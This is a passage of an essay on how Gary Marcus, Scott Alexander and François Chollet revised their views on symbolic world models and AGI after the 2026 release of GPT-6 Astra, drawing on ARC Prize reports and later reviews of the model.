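Marcus called Astra impressive on the day of its release. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he wrote that he had campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, and that it was "*extraordinarily* vindicating" to see an OpenAI system build them. He thinks the key question is how robust this ability is, and he expects many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. He also complained that little is known about how the system works. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports that he objected to people announcing AGI's arrival without defining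 it, and that he thinks Astra falls short of the usual definitions.

In 2022 he saw no qualitative change between models, but he now accepts that at least one system builds world models and asks how far they extend.

Alexander gave his most recent view of the old argument in Astral Codex Ten in 2025, when the picture bet ended. He wrote that models move from shallow patterns to deeper ones, and that when the patterns are as deep as those people can match, "we call that 'real understanding'". He made an exception for a kind of mental agency that people still had much more of, but considered this a large difference of degree.

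Alexander and Marcus can both claim Astra as a success because they never quite agreed on what would count as one. In 2022 Alexander gave a 40% chance that AGI would arrive without another paradigm shift. Marcus, in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, gave a 90% chance that AI needed one and an 80% chance that it would have to include symbol manipulation. One thing he would have counted was a language model that worked within a larger system and could store and read symbolic statements in a memory. Astra's notes come close to that, but ARC Prize describes Astra as inventing the notation itself, which is closer to Alexander's view that a trained network can develop world models without anyone building them in.

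So Marcus seems to have been right that explicit rules are a good way to handle an unfamiliar situation, and Alexander that a network can learn to produce them. This is a difficulty for the claim that abstract understanding and statistical competence never differed in kind. If a model does much better at a game once it has written down how the game works, then it is worth distinguishing having the rule from having a feel for the game, even if training on patterns led to both.

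Chollet has also changed his view. He used to call language models a dead end on the way to AGI, and he once said that OpenAI had set back progress by five to ten years, a remark that Afifi-Sabet reprinted in 2026 in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*. Alberto, in *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes him calling Astra a "step change". ARC Prize, whose report Chollet reviewed, sees real progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games in its test have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. A fourth version of the test is due in early 2027.

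Melanie Mitchell objected in her 2025 work on grid puzzles that a correct answer can come from an unintended rule. This objection is weaker against ARC-AGI-3, where a player who misunderstands the controls soon makes a wrong move. But a rule that works on every level of one game might still fail outside it, and a set of closed games covers only a few kinds of new situation.

Later reports on the Astra models support some of this caution. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by late November 2026. Zvi writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the model solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wants. This is one reviewer's summary of mostly negative feedback, not an experiment. It is still relevant because guessing what somebody wants from an ambiguous request is a new problem almost every time, and there is seldom a checker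 for the answer.
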